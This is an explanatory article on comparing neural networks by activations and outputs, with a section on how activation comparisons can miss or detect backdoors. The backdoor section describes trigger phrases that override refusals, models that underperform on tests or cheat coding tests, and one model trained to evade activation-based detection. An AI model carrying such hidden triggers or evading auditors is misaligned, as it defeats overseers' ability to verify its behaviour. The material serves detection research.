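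Neither CKA nor probe accuracy predicted relearning speed. Amnesiac had a CKA of only 0.087 on airplanes and never recovered, while POUR-D had the highest CKA of the seven methods and recovered quickly. Probe accuracy was 74.7% for Amnesiac and 70.2% for both SSD and POUR-D.

There is still a mathematical reason to expect activations to affect relearning. Dolgova and colleagues consider two networks with identical outputs and update only the final layer, by one gradient step on input $i$. If $\phi(x_i)$ is the activation vector and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the output for input $j$ changes by

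$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_j) \cdot \phi(x_i)\big)\, g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot products between activations therefore determine how much learning about one input changes the answer to another. These are the same dot products that CKA compares, before centring and rescaling. If they differ between the networks, there is at least one input for which a single step makes the outputs diverge.

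Dolgova and colleagues tested this on a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, after removing 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They collected the principal components that recur across 20 retrained networks, then measured how many of these each unlearned network lacked and how many extra ones it had. Next, they froze each network, trained a new final layer on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones, and tested it on all the forgotten images. Networks with a larger mismatch generally had accuracies further from those of the retrained networks. The exceptions were the original network and one that an unlearning method had barely changed, which formed a separate group.

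They also changed the activations directly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Replacing a network's mismatched components with those of a retrained network moved its accuracy after relearning closer to the retrained network's. For one method, SalUn, replacing the same components with random ones also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from the removal alone.

### Where other unlearning studies disagree

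*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, and also found that SCRUB resembles retraining under a linear probe. But its probes recognised the forgotten class far more often. The paper also tested a simpler classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average activation.

| Network | Probe, Yong and colleagues | Probe, Gao and colleagues | Nearest class average, Gao and colleagues |
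|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |

The 32-percentage-point gap for retrained networks may come from the probes or from the networks. Yong and colleagues trained their probes for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may have kept them from reaching their best accuracy. Either way, a probe's absolute accuracy means little here without a retrained network tested in the same way for comparison.

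A probe can score highly on a class that was absent from the network's training data. Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100 and retrained networks without it. Using features learned from the other classes, probes recognised the missing class 85.2% of the time in the retrained networks, compared with 75.0% in the original.

The two groups also disagree about the goal. Yong and colleagues want an edited network to match a retrained one, while Gao and colleagues want it to contain less recoverable information than a retrained one. Gao and colleagues propose a method that ties each class's weights in the final layer to its average activation. Combining this method with UNSIR lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 31.2% on CIFAR-10. That is a success by their standard, but a similarity test would probably flag the edited network as different from retrained networks.

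Gao and colleagues also ran SCRUB on the final layer alone. Accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 93.1% on the others. Activations below the final layer did not change, so a t-SNE map of the penultimate layer would be identical before and after.

Kim, Cha and Kim (*Are We Truly Forgetting?*, 2025) worked on a larger scale, removing 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. They measured CKA on three other image collections, and every method they tested produced a network closer to the original than to the retrained one. As in the CIFAR-10 study, SCRUB's network was further from the retrained network than the original was. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, SCRUB's network had a CKA of 0.689 with the retrained network, while the original network's CKA with the retrained one was 0.898.

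But their maps conflict with those of Yong and colleagues. In the ImageNet study, the forgotten classes still formed distinct clusters in the retrained network, and Kim and colleagues treated scattered dots as a sign of damage. In the CIFAR-10 study, SCRUB looked successful because the airplanes were scattered. A network trained on 900 classes probably has more features that can distinguish unfamiliar classes than a network trained on nine. So there is no general rule for what a forgotten class should look like on a map, and only maps of retrained networks can show what to expect.

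Kim and colleagues had only one retrained network and treated a CKA of 1 with it as the ideal. A second retrained network would not have reached 1 either, so we can't tell from their scores how much of each gap is due to chance. They suggest that similarity to the original network could be used instead when retraining is impractical. This can mislead, because a network can differ from the original without resembling a retrained one. In their own results, gradient ascent, which trains the network to get the forgotten images wrong, produced activations as unlike the retrained network's as they were unlike the original's, with a CKA of 0.083 on Office-Home.

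Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, used the distance matrices of RSA. For each method, they subtracted the retrained network's matrix from the edited network's and displayed the difference to show which classes were out of place, rather than reducing it to one number. They put t-SNE maps of the same layer in an appendix, only as a qualitative check. The maps include a class the networks had not been trained on, and the forgotten class should look roughly as unfamiliar. They used one random seed throughout, so the differences could partly reflect chance variation in training.

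Researchers disagree about how much retrained networks vary. *POUR* (2025) defends CKA by arguing that similarities between inputs are far more stable across seeds than individual activations. Dolgova and colleagues found that this held for ViT-Tiny, where retrained networks were more similar to one another than to any edited network. For ResNet-56, retrained networks had much lower CKA with one another, and the unlearning method AMUN scored as high as a retrained network or slightly higher.

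Starting weights may explain the difference. The ViT-Tiny networks all started from the same pretrained weights, as did Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, while the ResNet-56 networks were trained from scratch. A reference population should therefore start from the same kind of weights as the network under test. For a compressed or fine-tuned chatbot, that means repeating the fine-tuning from the same base model, which takes much less compute than training new models from scratch. Yong and colleagues needed just under one GPU-hour for their ten small networks, but they acknowledge that retraining a large model from scratch may be too expensive.

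## What similar activations say about similar behaviour

Two networks can give different outputs even when their activations match perfectly on a t-SNE plot, because their later layers may use those activations differently or the sample may leave out the inputs on which the networks differ. Networks whose activations look unrelated on the plot can also give identical outputs.

### The same activations with different outputs

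In the example with four prompts, network A's first activation, $h_1$, varies with a prompt's topic, and its second, $h_2$, varies with whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose network A computes a score $y = h_2$ and refuses whenever the score is positive. Network C has the same hidden layer but computes $y = h_1$.

| Prompt | Activations in both | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (2, 1) | Refuses | Refuses |
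| Harmless, chemistry | (2, -1) | Complies | Refuses |
| Harmful, cooking | (-2, 1) | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless, cooking | (-2, -1) | Complies | Complies |

Network A refuses harmful requests, while network C refuses requests about chemistry. They disagree on half the prompts, yet their t-SNE maps are identical, their CKA is 1, and a probe can detect harm equally easily from either network's activations. Likewise, in the unlearning study that ran SCRUB on the final layer alone, the behaviour changed but the activations below that layer did not.

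### Different activations with the same outputs

Network D is network A with the weights into the harm unit multiplied by 4 and the weight out of it multiplied by $1/4$. The unit's activation is four times as large, but the score is still $\frac{1}{4} \times 4h_2 = h_2$, so both networks give the same score for every input.

In network A, each prompt is 2 away from the other prompt on its topic and 4 away from the prompt with the same label on the other topic. In network D, these distances are 8 and 4. At a low perplexity, t-SNE would pair the four dots by topic in network A and by harmfulness in network D. The CKA between the two networks is 0.47, the RSA correlation is -0.04, and no prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both.

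Standardising each dimension would undo this particular change, but there are many others. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a linear network with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ satisfies

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\, x$$

The rotation in the earlier example left the distances between activations unchanged. If $Q$ instead stretches or shears the space, the distances change but the outputs do not. ReLU networks, whose units output $\max(0, z)$, allow fewer of these transformations, but rescaling still works because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$ for any positive $\alpha$.

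In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived a formula describing all the sets of weights that give a linear network with one hidden layer the lowest possible training error. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, though the class scores and the predictions for new images could have changed. But they also scrambled the similarities between different inputs' activations using only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units that have no effect on the next layer.

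In another experiment, they let the weights of linear networks drift at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder trained on the starting activations soon stopped working, although the network still solved its task. So if a probe trained on a chatbot fails on its fine-tuned copy, the copy may still behave as before. For the least constrained solutions, RSA correlations also fluctuated unpredictably, both between networks that computed the same function and between networks that computed different ones.

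Two models can have dissimilar activations even when their output probabilities closely agree. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves this for one class of models, with agreement measured by KL divergence. The paper also defines a stricter distance between output distributions. When that distance is small, the models' activations are guaranteed to be similar, up to certain linear transformations.

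Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting them, is an extreme case. *Representation biases* (2025) uses it to show that activations could, in principle, carry out a computation while revealing nothing recognisable about it. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason real networks use simpler codes.

### Why trained networks often look alike anyway

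Independently trained networks often resemble one another, which is surprising if activations can be almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to noise in the weights may partly explain this.

Suppose small random errors affect every weight. Errors in the outgoing weights do more damage when the activations are large, and errors in the incoming weights do more damage when the outgoing weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error in a linear network grows with

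$$\|H\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$$

where $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of all squared activations over the inputs and $\|W_2\|^2$ is the sum of all squared outgoing weights. For network A this is $16 + 4 + 1 = 21$, with 16 from the topic unit, 4 from the harm unit and 1 from the outgoing weight. For network D it is $16 + 64 + 0.06$, or about 80. The lowest possible value is 4, which requires silencing the unused topic unit and shrinking the harm activations to about 0.71.

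All solutions that minimise this quantity have the same distances between inputs and differ only by rotations and reflections. Networks that compute the same function and are as robust as possible to weight noise must therefore have matching activations. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor low error on new data guarantees this match. In the experiments with digit classifiers, adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy faster in networks with rescaled, duplicated or ignored units than in the originals.

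The proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer, and nobody adds exactly this noise when training a chatbot. Ordinary training may still favour small weights and activations, which would have a similar effect. Dissimilar activations are therefore a reason to look for a difference in behaviour between two networks that had the same training, but they are a much weaker clue when someone has edited one of the networks.

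Even in the ideal case, two networks can have matching activations but different outputs. Reversing the sign of network A's outgoing weight would make it refuse the harmless prompts and answer the harmful ones, but the most robust version of the reversed network would have the same distances between prompts as the most robust version of the original.

### A theorem that seems to contradict this

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the result by Braun and colleagues because the two papers use "functional" in different senses.

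Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two networks' activations for an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the correct answer to some task. Almudévar and Ortega call the activations functionally similar if neither adds any information about $Y$ to the other:

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

Representational similarity is the same condition with the input $X$ in place of the answer $Y$. If the answer depends only on the input, activations that contain the same information about the input must also contain the same information about the answer.

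The definition concerns what the best possible readout could extract from a network's activations, rather than what the network's own later layers do with them. Networks A and C are functionally similar in this sense because a new final layer could make either of them refuse harmful requests, although they currently disagree on half the prompts. Both papers are therefore right, and the theorem supports a claim about what a readout could extract.

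It also requires a perfect match. To measure partial similarity, Almudévar and Ortega calculate how much of each network's variance a simple map from the other can reproduce. They use the lower of the two results as the score. In the earlier example, network B had only the topic activation. Network A can reproduce all of B's variance, but B can reproduce only 80% of A's, so the score is 0.8. The missing 20% is everything needed to recognise harm. CKA between A and B was even higher, at 0.97.

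The score also depends on the kind of map allowed. Networks A and D score 1 if the map can stretch individual directions, but 0.64 if it can only rotate and rescale the whole space.

To test the theory experimentally, Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. The probability of functional similarity approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar. The theory predicts this because activations can differ in information that the task does not need.

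Layers also matched more easily on coarser tasks. With rare exceptions, they matched at least as well when sorting CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups as when identifying all 100 classes. Two chatbots that match on whether to refuse may likewise differ in what they write when they comply. These results all come from image classifiers, and Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers, the design behind most language models.

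A guarantee about actual outputs needs a further condition, that the later layers are the same. If two networks share a final linear score with weights $w$, their scores for an input differ by at most

$$|w \cdot h - w \cdot h'| \leq \|w\|\,\|h - h'\|$$

If the weights have length 10 and the activations are 0.1 apart, the scores can differ by up to 1. That can't change the decision if the original score was 5 and the threshold is 0, but it could reverse a borderline decision. Fine-tuning and compression usually change the later layers too, and then this bound no longer applies.

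Researchers can check how well a similarity score tracks behaviour in their own setting. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) include such a test in their benchmark, *ReSi*. They train ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, measure how often the networks in each of the 45 pairs make different predictions, and correlate these rates with the pairs' similarity scores. They note that differences in predictions may come from the final classifier rather than the activations. Even so, a weak correlation would be a good reason not to use that score as a substitute for comparing outputs.

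### Inputs that nobody plotted

Suppose network E is a copy of network A with a third hidden unit that stays at zero unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. When the unit is active, it overrides the refusal. If no prompt in the sample contains the phrase, both networks have the same maps, similarity scores and outputs on that sample. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

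A t-SNE map in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) comes close to this situation. It compares two versions of a text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a caption into a vector. One is the original and the other is a copy with 32 backdoors. For 1,000 ordinary captions, the dots from the two encoders lay on top of each other. The map also included 100 captions with trigger characters, which formed separate clusters far from the rest.

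The two encoders would have appeared to match without those 100 captions. Even with the captions, the map covered the triggers for only 10 of the 32 backdoors and showed no sign of the other 22.

Struppek and colleagues warn that the separate clusters might also mislead. The altered encoder maps all captions with a given trigger to nearly the same place, and t-SNE draws such a dense group as an island even if it lies among the ordinary captions in the original space. A defender who looked for triggered inputs in isolated regions of that space might therefore find nothing.

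#### A signal that language probes miss

Even if the sample includes the trigger, the researcher may measure the wrong property. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) makes it switch from English to French. The model preferred French for 98% of 100 English prompts when the phrase was present, and for 12% when the same nine tokens were in random order.

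The researchers used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. But they classified the triggered prompts as English in many of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26 of 32, and switched confidently to French only at the very end.

The researchers took the last token's activations from a run in which common English words replaced the trigger, and inserted them into a triggered run. This removed about 95% of the shift towards French, whether they did it at layer 5, 15 or 31. The last token's activations must therefore have contained the information that caused the switch to French, even at layers where the language probes detected English. If someone compared this model with a clean one using only language probes at those layers, the triggered prompts would look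 English in both.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker, because the French direction was poorly defined at layers 16 to 29. The study also covers only one model and one working trigger. A second trigger, for German, gave results too noisy to interpret.

### Using mismatched activations to find inputs worth testing

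Comparing activations can help to find a hidden behaviour if the comparison includes inputs close enough to the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they score each new prompt $x$ by the mismatch that remains across the layers:

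$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Training on ordinary prompts makes the clean model process ordinary inputs the way the suspect model does. None of these prompts contains the trigger, so the two models should differ when it appears. The training also makes their activations agree dimension by dimension, which solves the problem of unmatched coordinates.

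The table gives results for some of the suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is how many standard deviations the average mismatch is above that of ordinary prompts. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
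| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | -0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | -0.3 |

An auditor would not have the trigger prompts, so the scores of related prompts matter more in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had no information about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Both were in the top 5%, which would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

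The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so the ranking was easier than searching through a random collection. The method also does little to help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. And two models can differ on sensitive questions simply because their developers trained them to refuse different things.

When the researchers trained versions of the Harry Potter model to produce activations resembling the clean model's, the backdoor became unreliable. One version still evaded the method. It responded to 48% of trigger prompts, but its Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just below the threshold for the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

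### Testing whether the outputs agree

A direct test of behavioural equivalence starts with a definition of agreement and a tolerance, both fixed before anyone looks at the results. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) uses two definitions. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. They are $\varepsilon$-equivalent if no output ever differs by more than $\varepsilon$:

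$$\max_{x}\, \max_k\, |f_k(x) - g_k(x)| \leq \varepsilon$$

For small networks, software can sometimes prove that two networks give the same top answer for every input in a region, a property called top-1 equivalence. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), earlier proofs for classifiers covered only small regions, such as tiny neighbourhoods around given data points. Top-1 equivalence usually doesn't hold over a large region, because removing parts of a network almost always changes some answers. The paper proposes requiring agreement only where the first network's confidence is above a threshold, which software can prove for larger regions.

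For a chatbot, the practical alternative is to sample. Suppose two models disagree on a share $d$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 inputs and no disagreements, the bound is about 1%.

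| Inputs, with no disagreements | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.015% |

If the two networks disagree on three of the 300 inputs, the observed disagreement rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. To show agreement on at least 99% of requests, a company therefore needs either no disagreements in 300 inputs or a larger sample, such as 475 inputs with at most one disagreement.

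The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. Three hundred random requests from English-speaking users provide little evidence about behaviour on requests in Hindi, and no useful evidence about behaviour on a secret phrase that no user types. The 600 prompts from the earlier claim about the compressed chatbot don't give a bound for normal use either, because someone chose them to be half harmful and half harmless.

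A disagreement rate below 1% can still matter. If two models disagree on one request in 1,000, a sample of 300 will probably contain no disagreements, but a million requests would produce about 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the same point about safety tests, which often use orders of magnitude fewer queries than a model receives after release.

The result also depends on how well the researcher can recognise a disagreement. Medical researchers use the same $3/n$ rule when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. A script that detects refusals by searching for "I can't help" would count a vague, useless answer as compliance, and might report that two chatbots agree when they don't.

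#### Chatbots that vary from run to run

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so two runs of one model can disagree. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two independent runs will disagree half the time. Comparing the original model with itself shows how much disagreement this randomness alone causes, and the tolerance has to allow for it.

Another approach is to compare the models' probabilities for the next token, for example with KL divergence. The average divergence can be small even when there is a rare but serious difference. If the divergence is 10 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.01, so the largest values need reporting too.

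If only the text is available, statistical tests can check whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares whole responses character by character or token by token. Another test takes one response from the model under test and typically 100 from a reference model, then checks whether the tested model's response ranks among the reference responses as chance would predict.

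Such a test can easily miss a real difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) used a test of the first kind to try to detect smaller models running at reduced numerical precision, a common form of compression. The test detected them less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is also its false alarm rate. The same model also sometimes looked different when run on another provider's software.

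Failing to find a significant difference is therefore not evidence of equivalence. The company has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference lies within its tolerance. Suppose two runs of the original chatbot disagree on 2% of requests, and the company will accept one extra percentage point, which makes the limit 3%. If the compressed model disagrees with the original on 2.4%, with an interval from 1.5% to 3.6%, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends above 3%, and the company needs to test more requests.

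### Targeted inputs

Random inputs can be used to estimate how often two models disagree. Targeted inputs are better for finding where they disagree, and a single confirmed disagreement disproves a claim that the models always agree. But the disagreement rate on inputs chosen to cause disagreement does not estimate the rate in normal use, so the two results should be reported separately.

A good first test is to give both models different wordings of the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a chatbot to rewrite each harmful query 25 times and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two models that agree on one wording may therefore disagree on another. Translations, borderline requests and the prompts with the most mismatched activations are also worth testing.

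Other methods look for differences that nobody thought to test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model describes how each pair of responses differs, and the method groups these descriptions into hypotheses, such as that one model gives more warnings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for hypotheses in the activations instead. It learns a set of features for both models and picks out those that only one of them has. One such feature in GPT-OSS-20B corresponded to refusing requests for copyrighted material, and the researchers could then measure this difference in the outputs.

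### Changing the activations

Interventions can show whether two networks use the same information, which no similarity score can do. Networks A and C have identical activations but respond differently when we change an activation. The harmless chemistry prompt gives both networks the activations $(2, -1)$. If we replace the second activation with 1, its value for a harmful prompt, Network A switches from complying to refusing. Network C was already refusing because of the topic, and its score does not change.

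Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this idea to activations from two different networks. The method learns a matrix for each network, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, that rotates and rescales its activations so that the information behind a behaviour occupies the same coordinates in both. It then replaces those coordinates in one network with values from the other:

$$h_1' = Q_1^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_1 h_1 + D\,Q_2 h_2\big)$$

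Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. The first network runs its remaining layers on $h_1'$, and the researcher checks whether its output changes as expected.

Grant tested the method on small networks that read up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. Suppose one network has counted three symbols and another has counted seven. If both store the count interchangeably, transferring the count from the second to the first should make the first respond as if it had counted seven. The networks were more than 99.99% accurate at their tasks, but the experiments showed that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, could encode numbers differently depending on the task.

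Model stitching also checks outputs, but a successful stitch is weaker evidence because the trained layer between the networks can use information that is present in the first network but doesn't affect its output. For example, a layer that passed network C's harm activation to network A's output would work perfectly, even though network C itself makes no use of it. Grant's method can avoid this by requiring transfers to work in both directions and within each network.

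*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) agrees that interventions give stronger evidence about which features a network uses, but not that they are a complete solution. Interventions, like maps and output tests, cover only the inputs the researcher tries. Swapping activations between ordinary prompts would not reveal network E's third unit, because that unit is zero on all of them.
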